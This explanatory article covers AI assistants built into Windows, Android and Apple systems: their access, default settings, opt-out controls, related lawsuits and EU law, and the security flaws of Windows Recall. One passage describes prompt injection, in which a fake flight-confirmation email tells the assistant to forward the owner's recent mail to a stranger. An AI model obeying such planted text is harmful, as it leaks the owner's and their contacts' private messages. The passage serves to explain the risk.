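# AI assistants built into operating systems by default: the consequences for safety

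## What does it mean to build an AI assistant into the operating system?

An operating system (OS), such as Windows, Android or Apple's iOS, is the software that runs a device and controls what each app can access. A built-in assistant is an AI assistant that ships with the operating system and has access that ordinary apps lack. It can read the screen, search the owner's mail and messages, and carry out tasks inside other apps. As of late 2026, the three big platform owners (the companies that control an operating system and its updates) all offer one. Microsoft has Copilot, Google has Gemini and Apple has Siri AI.

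Siri dates from 2011 and Google Assistant from 2016, but the software behind phone assistants has since changed. Voss explains in *The OS That Brought Its Own AI* that older assistants routed a query to a known destination, while a language model (the kind of AI that powers chatbots) interprets the request, works out which data matters and picks the tools to call. Such an assistant becomes more useful as it gains access to more data and tools, so its maker has a continuing reason to widen that access. Yet the same companies spent years designing their systems to keep programs isolated from one another.

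### Sandboxes, permissions and the exception

On a phone, each app runs in a sandbox, which stops it from reading other apps' data. A game, for example, can't open a banking app's files. When an app needs data or a function outside its sandbox, such as the contacts list, the location or the camera, it asks for permission, which the user or an administrator can grant. Windows is less strict with traditional desktop programs, which run with the rights of whoever started them and can usually open that person's documents without asking.

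This scheme suits apps that do one job each, but an assistant has to work across apps. A strict sandbox would leave it about as useful as a chatbot that relies on the user to paste things in. So the platform owner makes exceptions, in roughly two ways. Apps can share data and offer tasks through a channel that the assistant may use, or the assistant can look at an app's screen and tap through it as a person would.

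Android can give an assistant access to apps through system interfaces or let it tap through their screens. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, which explain a July 2026 decision ordering Google to open 11 Android features to rival assistants, describe both methods. Google's services use AppSearch to search data that apps have stored on the phone, and App Functions let an app offer tasks such as "send a message". Computer Control runs an app in a separate virtual window and taps through it step by step while the user does something else.

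The operating system still keeps apps separate, so a game can't get into a banking app. But the assistant can now work in many apps, and anyone who manages to steer it may get past barriers that would have stopped a malicious app.

### Four things that "default" can mean

People use "default" to mean four different things about an AI assistant: it comes preinstalled, it is already switched on, it opens when the user presses the main button or speaks the wake word, or it has access that rivals lack. An assistant can meet some of these conditions and not others.

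Some AI software comes installed with the operating system but turned off. Microsoft (2025) describes one example, a Windows setting for "experimental agentic features". An agent is an AI system that carries out several steps on a user's behalf, such as opening apps and sending messages. The setting came with test versions of Windows and did nothing until an administrator turned it on.

AI features can also be on without being opened through the main button. On Android, one app at a time can hold the assistant "role", and the phone sends the button press and the wake word to that app. The owner can set the role to "None". Voss points out that on a Google Pixel phone, this stops the button and the wake word from opening an assistant, but the AI features inside the phone, messages and recorder apps stay available until the owner turns each one off.

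The button can also be switched from one assistant to another. Until September 2026, Android phone owners could switch back to Google Assistant through a menu in the Gemini app. Gemini stayed on the phone, but the button opened Google Assistant.

Privileged access is also separate from preinstallation. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, comes preinstalled on Android devices, and other developers can already use it. Computer Control is on those devices too, but as of July 2026 only Google's own services could use it.

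Distinguishing these kinds of default matters because a remedy for one often leaves the others in place. For example, assigning the button to a rival does not give that rival Computer Control, and Gemini would stay on the phone even if Computer Control were open to everyone.

### One request, step by step

The European Commission sorts its 11 Android features into four groups: invocation, context, actions and resources. The grouping comes from competition law, but it also describes fairly well how any of these assistants works. Suppose someone says to their phone, "Tell my sister when my flight lands."

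The first step is invocation. To recognize when a user is addressing it, the phone runs a detector that constantly checks sound from the microphone for the wake phrase, even when the display is off or the device is in standby. When the detector picks up the phrase, the phone opens the assistant and passes it the request. A long press on a button also opens the assistant, without the need for constant listening.

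The assistant then needs context, because the sentence contains no name, phone number or flight number. It finds the sister in the contacts, searches the mail for a booking confirmation, takes the flight number from it, and checks the arrival time on the web. If the owner has two sisters, it may have to read old messages to guess which one is meant. (Windows users can also turn on Recall, which saves snapshots of the screen for later searching.) So far the assistant has only looked things up, but it has already searched the owner's contacts and mail to do so.

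Context also includes text written by other people. An airline wrote that confirmation email, but anyone can send an email that looks like one. Prompt injection is text in a message, file or web page that an AI model wrongly treats as an instruction. A fake confirmation could include a line telling the assistant to forward the owner's recent mail to a stranger. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which advises journalists on digital security, warns that such attacks can be particularly damaging with agents, because agents often have private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send things out. The assistant needs all three to handle the flight request.

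The assistant then takes the sister's number and the arrival time and sends a message in the owner's name. If the messaging app offers a "send a message" task, the assistant fills in the recipient and the text and touches nothing else. If the assistant has to work through the screen instead, it opens the app in its own window, finds the conversation, types the message and presses send. While doing this, it can see whatever else is on that screen.

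The request is ambiguous, as real requests tend to be. It could mean "send her the arrival time now" or "message her once I'm on the ground". If the owner meant the second, the assistant has to keep checking the flight for hours while the phone is in a pocket, then send a message that nobody has reviewed.

All of this takes processor time, memory and the right to keep running in the background, which the European Commission counts as a feature of its own. It also requires an AI model. An on-device model runs on the phone or computer itself, so it can respond faster, work without a connection and process the data locally. Heavier requests go to the company's servers, along with the data required to answer them, which in this case might be the flight number and the sister's name, or the whole email.

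The owner may have no way of knowing whether a request was processed on the device or on a remote server. On Pixel phones, according to Voss, Google decides what is processed locally and what is processed remotely, and the interface does not show this division. The Freedom of the Press Foundation reports that most basic queries to Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its AI features, stay on the device, while Copilot and Gemini send significant amounts of data to servers that Microsoft and Google can access.

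Remote processing also allows server-side changes, which a company makes on its own computers and which take effect without an update to the device. For example, Google could replace the large model behind Gemini overnight without changing any files on a user's phone.

The sister and her flight are invented, but Apple advertises much the same sequence. MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant* (2026) reproduces an example in which a user asks Siri what a relative suggested doing on an upcoming visit. Siri searches the user's messages, which mention a plan to bake a family recipe. It then finds the instructions in an old email from the relative and adds the ingredients to a grocery list in the Reminders app. Both the messages and the email contain text that somebody else wrote.

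### Where the three platforms stand in late 2026

Google has gone furthest in replacing its earlier assistant. In early August, Sharma (2026), in *Google finally reveals exactly when your Android phone will lose Google Assistant*, reported on emails in which Google told users that it would start removing Google Assistant from eligible phones on 4 September. Google said the removal would take several weeks and that users could not switch back afterwards. By 28 September the change was rolling out widely, according to Li (2026), in *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android*. A day later Simons (2026), in *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*, looked for the option to switch back on a Samsung, a POCO and a vivo phone and found it on none of them. The change does not affect some cheap or old phones because, according to Voss, Gemini needs Android 10 and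 at least 2 gigabytes of memory.

Apple released Siri AI on 14 September 2026 as part of iOS 27, macOS 27 and its other yearly updates (Apple, 2026). It can draw on messages, emails and photos, answer questions about what is on the screen, and act inside apps. iPhone owners open it with "Hey Siri", the side button or a swipe down from the top of the screen. On iPads and Macs, it is part of Spotlight, the system's search box.

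Siri AI is built in but not universally available. It launched as a beta, in English only, with five more languages due in October. AppleInsider's *Siri AI will launch in beta, complicated by daily usage caps* (2026) also lists fees and regional restrictions. Holt (2026) noted in *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27, macOS Golden Gate* that availability in the EU and China was still unsettled on release day.

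Microsoft has been scaling back Copilot, at least in the visible parts of Windows. In 2025 it announced Ask Copilot, which let users replace the taskbar's Windows search box with one that runs on Copilot. Only a small group of testers got it. In August 2026 Microsoft switched the test off while it merged its consumer and workplace Copilot apps, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft disables Windows 11's new "Ask Copilot" Taskbar feature*. The merged desktop app has areas for Home, Code and Autopilot, according to the title of a Windows 11 Forum post, *Microsoft Introducing new Unified Copilot Desktop App with Home, Code, and Autopilot*.

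Copilot is due to return to the search box in selected markets late in 2026. Testers of Ask Copilot could not turn the Copilot part off, but the new version will be opt-in, meaning off until the user turns it on (opt-out means on until the user turns it off). Windows Central's *Copilot is coming to Windows 11's new Search UI later this year* connects the change to Microsoft's promise, earlier in the year, to cut back Copilot across Windows.

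The new Windows 11 search box can change settings, open apps and answer text messages, even if the user never opts in to Copilot. Microsoft included it in its November preview update, according to Giret (2026), in *Microsoft Releases November Preview Updates for Windows 11*.

Windows agents that click, type and scroll through apps are harder to classify. In December 2025 Microsoft described them as an experiment for testers and ran them in an "agent workspace", a separate Windows session with its own account. Products of this kind can change a lot in a year, so Microsoft's approach may have changed since then.

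### Devices and people

The install base of a system or feature is all the devices that have it. Its size limits how many devices an assistant can reach, but the number of people who use the assistant is a different figure, and headline figures often conflate the two.

Apple has more than 2.5 billion active devices in use, a figure chief executive John Ternus confirmed on 2 November 2026, according to AppleInsider's *Over 2.5 billion active devices gives Apple Services a massive audience* (2026). This is an upper limit on the number of devices with Siri AI, and probably a high one, because it includes every product category, older hardware, and devices in countries and languages that Siri AI doesn't yet cover. Siri also happens to handle more than 2.5 billion requests a day, according to AppleInsider's *Over 2.5 billion daily Siri requests put Apple's AI overhaul in perspective* (2026). The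 number of people using it is lower, since one person can make several requests a day.

Google chief executive Sundar Pichai announced on 28 October 2026 that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) specifies that this is a monthly figure, and that it grew by more than half in a year. The figure does not show how many Android phones have Gemini, because it includes people who use the iPhone app and excludes people who have Gemini installed but never open it. The European Commission estimates that around 60% of Europe's mobile users are on Google's version of Android.

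Microsoft released version 26H2 of Windows 11 on 29 September 2026 and was rolling it out to all eligible PCs by 19 November, according to *Windows 11 Version 26H2 Availability Expands to All Eligible PCs* (Giret, 2026). This shows how quickly Microsoft can offer new software to all of those PCs, but not how many people open Copilot.

### How this differs from installing a chatbot app

Someone who downloads a chatbot app has chosen to use it. The app runs in a sandbox, and on a phone it mostly receives what the user types, pastes or photographs.

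The contrast in privilege is easy to overstate. Several companies now offer agents that work through a web browser, and these often ask for the user's email, calendar and credit card details, as the Freedom of the Press Foundation describes. A person who agrees to all of it could end up about as exposed as the owner of any phone with a built-in assistant. But an outside developer has to ask for access under rules the platform owner writes, while the company behind a built-in assistant writes those rules itself.

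A platform owner can put an assistant on a huge number of devices with an update, while a chatbot company has to win users one download at a time. A flaw in a built-in assistant is also present on every device that has that version, including those of people who have never deliberately used the assistant.

A built-in assistant also affects people who never chose it. Many Android owners who were content with Google Assistant in August had Gemini by October. In the Windows test versions, an administrator who turned on the agent setting turned it on for everyone with an account on that PC. The sister waiting to hear about the flight may not use an AI assistant, but her messages are on a phone where one can search them.

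## Do people choose a built-in assistant, and can they refuse it?

People tend to keep whatever settings they start with, including ones that hardly any of them would have picked. Leaving a built-in assistant on is therefore weak evidence that someone chose it, though a platform owner can describe it as a choice because almost every such assistant comes with some way to turn it off.

### How much a default decides

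The best-known evidence comes from a US pension plan. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large company that changed how employees joined its 401(k), a retirement account that workers fund from their wages. Employees hired before April 1998 had to sign up themselves. The company automatically enrolled those hired later, putting 3% of their pay into a low-risk money market fund, but let them decline or change the terms. By mid-1999, 86% of the automatically enrolled group were in the plan, compared with 49% of people hired in the year before the change, who had had at least as long to join.

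About 60% of the participants in the automatic group kept both the default 3% rate and the default money market fund, a combination that only about 1% of the earlier participants had picked. For an assistant, the equivalent default settings include which apps it can read and how long the company keeps the conversations.

The comparison with pensions is imperfect. Joining a pension plan is tedious and easy to put off, while an assistant that keeps popping up gives users a reason to look for the setting that turns it off. But users get no such reminder of its access to their mail and messages, so inertia there is probably at least as strong as it is with pensions.

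*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). By the usual conversion, this would raise uptake from 50% to about 75%. Results varied widely. Several studies found no significant effect, and two found that the default made people less likely to choose the option. Defaults worked better in consumer settings, and when people saw them as a recommendation or as something they already had. An assistant that comes with a new phone, chosen by the company that designed the phone's software, fits these conditions well. The studies predate assistants of this kind, so the 0.68 is a guide to the likely direction and rough size of the effect.

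The US court case over Google's search engine offers evidence from the same industry. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly by paying browser and phone makers to make its search engine the default. Google paid them $26.3 billion in 2021. It had estimated internally that it would lose 60–80% of its searches on Apple devices if it lost the default position there. Bing handled about 80% of searches in Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, although its share of the whole US market was in single digits.

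The Edge figure overstates the power of the default, because many people who prefer Google install Chrome. Google's own estimate is harder to dismiss, since the company used it to decide how much to pay. People may be even less likely to switch assistants than search engines, because a rival assistant may be unable to act inside other apps, whereas a rival search engine works about as well on the same phone. In September 2025 Mehta barred Google from exclusive distribution deals for the Gemini app as well as for search.

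### Five ways to refuse

"Turning off the AI" can mean hiding the button, switching off a feature, stopping data collection, deleting data already stored by the company or on the device, or removing the software. A person who does one of these may reasonably think they have done the others. The table lists the main options on each platform.

| | Windows | Android | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the button | Turn off Copilot in the taskbar settings | Set the assistant role to "None" | Turn off "Hey Siri" and the side-button shortcut |
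| Switch off features | Separate switches for Recall and for Copilot in each Office app | Separate switches in Gemini's connected apps and in individual phone apps | One Apple Intelligence switch per device, with finer limits under Screen Time |
| Stop collection | Stop saving Recall snapshots; refuse AI training in Copilot's settings | Turn off Gemini Apps Activity, though Google still keeps chats for up to 72 hours | Decline to share Siri recordings |
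| Delete | Delete snapshots in Settings and chats in the Microsoft account | Delete Gemini activity, except chats that human reviewers have seen | Delete Siri history in Settings |
| Remove | Uninstall the Copilot app; other AI components stay | Often only "disable", depending on the phone | Turning off Apple Intelligence removes its on-device models; Siri stays |

On Windows, the visible assistant is easy to remove, but the controls for other AI features are scattered. According to Morgan, in *How to remove AI from your life*, an October 2026 guide from the UK consumer group Which?, owners can uninstall Copilot like any other app. Copilot in Word has to be turned off separately, and doing so leaves it on in Excel and PowerPoint, and on the person's other computers. People with a work or school account may not see the option, because their organization controls it. A Which? support adviser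 told Morgan that members ask how to remove Copilot in Office far more often than any other AI feature.

Some people want to remove built-in AI entirely. In *How to remove completely AI and all features on Windows 11?*, posted on Microsoft's support forum in March 2026, Denis (2026) asked for a command that would do this. An independent adviser replied that officially there was no way to remove the whole AI system, then listed what Denis could disable. The adviser doesn't speak for Microsoft, but Morgan's guide offers no such command either.

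On Android, the history setting and the access settings are easy to confuse. The Gemini Apps Activity setting, now called Keep Activity, mostly controls whether Google saves conversations and uses them to improve its models. Turning it off and deleting the history stops much of the collection but leaves the assistant working, though TechRadar's *How to turn off AI in the apps you use every day* presents turning off the setting as the way to disable Gemini. According to Google's privacy page for Gemini, the company keeps chats for up to 72 hours even with the setting off, and keeps chats that human reviewers have seen for up to three years, detached from the user's account.

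*How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (October 2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, argues that people should always be able to keep their data out of AI training. It links to EFF's *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, which explains why refusing training doesn't stop a tool from accessing the data. *Privacy Considerations* starts by helping readers work out whether they are already using AI. Which?'s *Google Gemini is accessing your data* lists several places to check for Gemini on a phone, including the app drawer, the Google app's settings and the default assistant menu.

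As documented, Apple's control is the simplest. UW–Madison's help page *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence* (2026) describes one switch per device, which also deletes the on-device models when a user turns it off. The page calls Apple Intelligence opt-in, which is doubtful as a general description because, according to Apple's release notes for iOS 18.3 in early 2025, setup would turn it on automatically. The page also predates iOS 27. *How to wipe AI from your life* (Schulz, November 2026) describes an iPhone owner whose phone updated overnight and began putting AI summaries she had not asked for on top of her text messages. Its instructions for limiting them start under Screen Time, a menu best known for parental controls. The case illustrates how hard the switch can be to find, though one owner's experience is weak evidence about Apple's defaults.

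### Google's notice about Phone, Messages and WhatsApp

In June 2025 Google told Android users by email that from 7 July Gemini would be able to help them use Phone, Messages, WhatsApp and Utilities, whether their Gemini Apps Activity was on or off. Many readers took this to mean that Gemini would start reading their WhatsApp chats even if they had refused.

Before the update, a user who turned off Gemini's activity setting also lost its connections to other apps, and some people used the setting as a crude way to block those connections. The update separated the two functions. Google responded to criticism by saying that the change was good for users, who could now place calls and send messages through Gemini without having Google review their conversations or train models on them. Google's help pages also said that the WhatsApp connection let Gemini send messages and start calls, but not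 read or summarize chats.

Google's defense is correct for people who wanted the functions without the history. But people who had turned off activity to keep Gemini away from their apps now had to find a second setting, and the email gave them poor directions to it. An email about an opt-out is a weak safeguard if recipients can't tell from it what the assistant will be able to read. EFF concluded from problems with WhatsApp on both Android and iPhones that neither Google nor Apple had offered clear ways to control which apps their AI could access.

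### Thele v. Google

A similar dispute reached court four months later, in November 2025, when Gmail user Thomas Thele sued Google in California over the "smart features" in Gmail, Chat and Meet, its email, messaging and video call services. He alleged that Google had first asked users to opt in to Gemini there, then switched it on for everyone. National Law Review notes that he said he had received no notice and given no consent, and that he wanted to represent US account holders in the same position. According to Claims Journal (2025), the complaint accused Google of using Gemini to exploit users' entire email history, including attachments.

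Google denied wrongdoing. When similar claims spread online that month, the company said that it had not changed anyone's settings, smart features had existed for years, and it did not train its Gemini model on Gmail content. The factual dispute is therefore about whether a default changed at all.

Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July 2026, before the court got that far, because Thele and a second plaintiff had not shown that Gemini had affected their own data, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). Wise gave them 21 days to amend the complaint. MLex's *Gmail users files amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported on 18 August that they had filed a new version, which accuses Google of presenting the feature as opt-in while turning it on by default.

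Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends technology companies in class actions, concludes that plaintiffs must allege what an AI tool did, not just what it could do. That is hard with a built-in assistant, because the user usually can't see which emails it processed, while the company can. Wise also refused to consider an order against future harm, partly because the plaintiffs could remove the risk by switching the feature off. This follows from the rules on who may sue, but it means a company that turns the feature on by default gets some protection in court from offering an off switch, even though most people never use it.

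### The Australian case over Copilot

To refuse an assistant, people also have to know that they can. In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft over Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel. The case is the clearest record so far of how a company told existing customers about an AI assistant they hadn't ordered, though it concerns Office apps and so offers little evidence about deep access to Windows.

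Microsoft added Copilot to Australian home subscriptions on 31 October 2024 and raised prices. The yearly Personal plan went from A$109 to A$159, and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365* alleges that two emails and a blog post left about 2.7 million customers believing they had to accept Copilot and the higher price or cancel. They could also move to a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but they learned of it only after selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page. If all 2.7 million had stayed for a year at the higher price, they would have paid an extra A$108 million to A$135 million.

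Ten days after the ACCC announced the case, Microsoft (2025) apologized for not being clearer about the plan without AI. It offered to refund the price difference to eligible subscribers who moved to Classic by the end of the year. This remedy was also opt-in, so subscribers who did nothing stayed on the Copilot plan and received no refund.

Microsoft is still fighting the case, and as of July 2026 the court had not ruled. According to Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), a law firm's account of the written defense, Microsoft admits the price rises and the wording of its messages, and admits that the messages did not mention Classic. It argues that Classic was a temporary "retention offer" for people about to leave, so the cancellation page was the natural place for it. It also argues that delivering new features is the essence of a software subscription, and points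 to later posts that did mention Classic. Maddocks expects Microsoft to struggle with these arguments, because the emails seemed to set out the customer's choices but left out the cheapest one.

The argument about subscriptions could be used outside Australia, and for operating systems. An operating system also keeps changing, so its maker could argue that a person who accepted updates had accepted whatever assistant came with them. Microsoft described Classic as a static product that it would eventually discontinue, so even customers who found the option could refuse Copilot only temporarily.

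Other regulators have followed. On 27 July 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into whether Microsoft gave subscribers clear information before renewal. The CMA has made no finding (CMA, *Microsoft*, 2026). British customers first got Copilot at no extra cost and were then moved automatically to a more expensive plan, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans*. The Copilot plan costs £84.99 a year and the Classic plan £59.99 (Stanciuc, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*, 2026). Italy's competition authority is also investigating (GRC Report, *UK CMA Investigates Microsoft Over Copilot Subscription Changes*).

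### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous choice, made through a statement or a clear action. Under its preamble, silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes don't count as consent. The EU's Court of Justice applied this rule in the 2019 Planet49 case, holding that a website could not get consent to cookies through a box it had ticked in advance. Withdrawing consent must also be as easy as giving it, so a company that relied on consent would have trouble defending an assistant that users can accept with one tap at setup but must go through five menus to switch off.

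But a company doesn't always need consent, which is only one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for using personal data. Another covers processing that a contract with the user requires, and a third covers the company's "legitimate interests", unless the interests and rights of the people concerned outweigh them. An opt-out default can be lawful under legitimate interests, although users have the right to object. Most people's inboxes also contain data about health, religion or politics, which needs a stronger justification, usually explicit consent. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests when they develop and run AI.

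The ePrivacy Directive separately requires a company to get consent before accessing information stored on a person's device, unless the access is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. "Tell my sister when my flight lands" is such a request, and it plausibly covers a search for the booking. Arguing that the request also covers indexing the whole mailbox in advance is harder. It is less clear how the rule applies when the data never leaves the phone.

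The GDPR also regulates defaults directly, whichever legal ground a company uses. Article 25 requires a company to process, by default, only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This covers the amount of data, the extent of the processing and the storage period. How much data an assistant can process by default therefore depends largely on how narrowly the company has to define the purpose. Almost all data looks necessary if the purpose is to "help with anything on the phone", but an assistant needs very little to "find a flight time when asked".

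According to Google's help page, Gmail's smart features are off by default in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Japan. Google can evidently run the same service with these features as opt-in when it has reason to.

### The person on the other end

The sister in the flight example never saw a setup screen for her brother's assistant, and no setting on her phone can stop it from reading the texts she sends him.

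If a woman texts her brother and his assistant processes the message, the GDPR mostly exempts him because it doesn't cover purely personal or household activity. It doesn't exempt a company that processes the data for him, so the company needs a legal ground for handling her words as well as his. Since it can't practically get consent from everyone who might text him, it will probably rely on legitimate interests, which requires it to weigh what she could reasonably expect. She could object in theory, but she would first have to know which assistant her brother uses.

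California's wiretapping law looks more promising for her because it requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent. Thele relied on that law, but the class in his original complaint covers only people with Google accounts, so it leaves out someone who writes to Gmail users from another service. In 2013 Judge Lucy Koh refused to accept that people without Gmail accounts had agreed to Google's scanning just by writing to someone who had one. A later suit on behalf of such people, *Matera v. Google*, settled in 2018 without a final ruling on the point.

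An assistant differs from a spam filter mainly in what it may do after reading a message. The filter only sorts the message, while the assistant may bring up its contents months later in answer to an unrelated request, or send them on to someone else. It is still reasonable to object that recipients have always been free to show a letter to a friend or have a secretary open the mail, and that spam filters have read everyone's email for decades with few complaints. But senders formed their expectations around people and filters, and many don't yet know what an assistant may do with their messages. Those expectations may change as assistants become familiar.

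Designers can at least tell the other person that an assistant is processing the conversation. When someone turns on Google's Scam Detection for phone calls, an on-device model listens for signs of fraud and the phone beeps to alert the caller. Text messages have no equivalent. Any member of a WhatsApp chat can block exports and the use of WhatsApp's own AI features in that chat, but this doesn't stop an assistant from reading the recipient's notifications or screen.

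### The case for switching it on

Every built-in assistant needs a default setting, and off can be the wrong one. A blind person may benefit more than anyone from an assistant that can describe the screen and work through a badly designed app, but an opt-in rule can keep them from using it if they have to find an unlabeled switch four menus deep. People with limited use of their hands face much the same problem.

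People who never change their settings are safer because companies turn on automatic security updates and spam filters by default. Some AI features protect them in the same way. Google's Scam Detection for text messages is on by default and runs on the device to check conversations with unknown senders. The version for phone calls is off by default. Google seems to have decided, sensibly, that listening to live calls requires clearer consent.

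A preinstalled assistant may also protect people from malware, because someone who already has a working assistant has less reason to download one from a search advertisement. In May 2023 Meta said that its security staff had found around ten families of malware posing as ChatGPT and similar tools since March.

These are good arguments for different things. The malware argument supports preinstalling an assistant, which can stay switched off. The accessibility argument supports an obvious way to start it, ideally on the first setup screen and usable without sight. Only the argument about people who never change settings supports turning a feature on by default, and it works best for narrow protective features that keep data on the device. None of them does much to justify letting an assistant search all of someone's mail before they've asked it to do anything.

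Platform owners could also make people choose. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll et al., 2009) studied a company that required new employees to say yes or no to its pension plan within 30 days. Enrollment was 28 percentage points higher than when the company waited for people to sign up, and nobody joined by inaction. An assistant's setup screen could work the same way, with equally prominent yes and no buttons and a plain explanation of what the assistant will read. The explanation would have to be plainer than Recall's. Recall is now opt-in, but Morgan warns that people easily agree to it during setup without realizing what it does.

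### Microsoft's retreat

Complaints have led at least one company to change its assistant faster than the courts have. In March 2026 Microsoft's head of Windows, Pavan Davuluri, promised to cut unnecessary Copilot buttons, starting with apps such as Notepad, Photos and the Snipping Tool. Over the summer Microsoft ended the Ask Copilot test and decided to make Copilot opt-in when it returns to the search box. In October the company announced that it was removing several Copilot options from the right-click menu for files, including those that summarize and compare files, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 cuts back some AI features*.

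Most of these changes hide buttons. This helps somewhat because people who never wanted Copilot are less likely to start it by accident, and the search box will be opt-in. But users can tell little from a missing button about what the assistant can still read. Microsoft mostly removed the visible parts of Copilot, which were the parts users had complained about.

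## What can the assistant see and keep, and does local processing protect it?

Recall, the Windows AI feature that records the most, saves searchable snapshots of the screen. It is the best-documented example of what AI in an operating system can see and keep. Recall has no Copilot button and isn't really an assistant, since it only answers searches. But an assistant needs much the same raw material, a searchable collection of what someone has read and written in many apps. Microsoft promised from the start that Recall's collection would stay on the PC, but the feature still ran into serious trouble. That makes it a good test of how well local processing protects users.

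### Recall's first design

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, a new class of laptop with a chip for running AI models. Every few seconds, Recall took a picture of the screen. Software on the PC read the text in the picture and saved the text in a database. Someone who had forgotten where they saw a sofa online could search for "sofa" and get back a picture of the page.

In *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*, Beaumont, a security researcher and former Microsoft employee, described running the software before its release on a machine without the special chip, and found the database in plain text. Microsoft had described the snapshots as encrypted, which was true only in that Windows encrypts the disk. This stops a thief from reading a stolen laptop that is switched off, but once the owner signs in, Windows decrypts the files for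 any program the owner runs, including malware.

Willison (2024) pointed out that this gave malware a single file to target. Beaumont tested this with an off-the-shelf infostealer, a kind of malware that copies passwords and other data. Microsoft's security software detected the infostealer but took more than ten minutes to act, and by then the malware had taken the Recall data.

Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a free tool that pulled out the snapshots and text. Arntz, in *Microsoft Recall snapshots can be easily grabbed with TotalRecall tool*, wrote that a thief would need administrator rights, but that most infostealers already obtain them. James Forshaw, a security researcher at Google, then showed a way to reach the files without those rights.

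Infostealers could steal passwords stored in browsers long before Recall, but Recall greatly increased how much they could take. It kept things that had never been files on the PC, such as a chat message or a test result on a clinic's website, and it could keep them after the original had disappeared.

Microsoft changed the design of Recall so that it would stay off unless the user turned it on, and searching it would require Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in by face, fingerprint or PIN (*Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*, 2024). On 13 June, five days before the planned launch, the company postponed the general release and announced that volunteer testers would get Recall first.

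### The redesign

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes the revised version of Recall, which now keeps its data in an enclave, an area of memory isolated from administrators and the rest of Windows, including the core of the operating system. Recall encrypts each snapshot with a separate key, and a security chip ties the keys to the user's sign-in.

Windows Hello verifies the user's identity before a search. The enclave then runs the search internally and releases only the results. The authorization expires after a while, and a limit on requests slows any program that tries to extract the whole collection.

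Recall also keeps an index of vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of text and images. They let a search match a description as well as an exact word. Microsoft encrypts the vectors too, because they may reflect private information from the snapshots.

Testers got the redesigned Recall in November 2024, and the public release began on 25 April 2025. Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025) still labeled Recall a "preview" and scheduled its European release for later that year. Recall runs only on Copilot+ PCs, which made up 15% of premium-priced laptops sold in the US over the 2024 holidays, so it was installed on a small share of Windows PCs.

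The new design fixed the worst problem. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers* reports that in December 2024 its reviewer could not open the database or the snapshot files outside the Recall app. But the reviewer could get into the app with a four-digit PIN instead of facial recognition. Microsoft describes the PIN as a fallback so that people don't lose their data if a sensor breaks. The PIN also worked from a second computer, through the remote-access program TeamViewer. Anyone who knows or can guess the PIN can therefore browse the collection.

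Hagenah released a new version of the tool in 2026. It runs as an ordinary program in the user's account, waits for the user to sign in to Recall, and then collects the data the enclave has already decrypted. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, the tool needs no administrator rights. Hagenah compared the design to a titanium vault door in a drywall wall. Microsoft rejected the finding, saying the tool needs local access as the signed-in user and stays within Recall's documented design.

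Microsoft has a point, since a program running in someone's Windows account can already do most of what that person can do, and Recall would be unusable if the enclave never released results. But in 2024 the company presented the time-outs as a restriction on malware that tries to "ride along" with a user's sign-in, and Hagenah's tool does more or less that. PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* reports the complaint that the architecture was meant to restrict this very scenario. The redesign protects well against a thief or another user of the same PC. Against malware in the owner's own account, it mostly forces the attacker to wait, which is better than the first version.

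### What the filter misses

Recall has a filter, on by default, that is supposed to skip screens showing passwords, card numbers or national ID numbers. Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall* explains that the filter runs on the device, so the check sends no data elsewhere.

Tom's Hardware's reviewer tested Recall in December 2024. It left out the card details at two real online shops, but it captured a card number typed in Notepad, even with "Capital One Visa" next to it, and a Social Security number in a loan application. It also captured a homemade web page that explicitly asked for a credit card number.

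Recall's filter seemed to have improved by August 2025. In The Register's *Tested* (2025), it blocked a homemade card form, Chrome's password manager and most Social Security numbers, but it still depended heavily on nearby words. When the tester removed phrases such as "Enter payment info" from the form, Recall captured the card number. It hid most of a Social Security number after "My SS#:" but saved all of it after "Soc:". It also skipped a photo of a passport, then saved the same photo when another window covered part of it.

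Each test involved one reviewer who was trying to make the filter fail, so neither gives a failure rate for ordinary use. But the examples are not unusual. Many people keep a list of passwords in a file that doesn't contain the word "password". A filter for card numbers also leaves other private information unprotected. Recall skipped the page with the tester's account number but saved the bank balance and a list of deposits, and it can't detect which websites someone would rather keep private.

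### Why Signal blocks it

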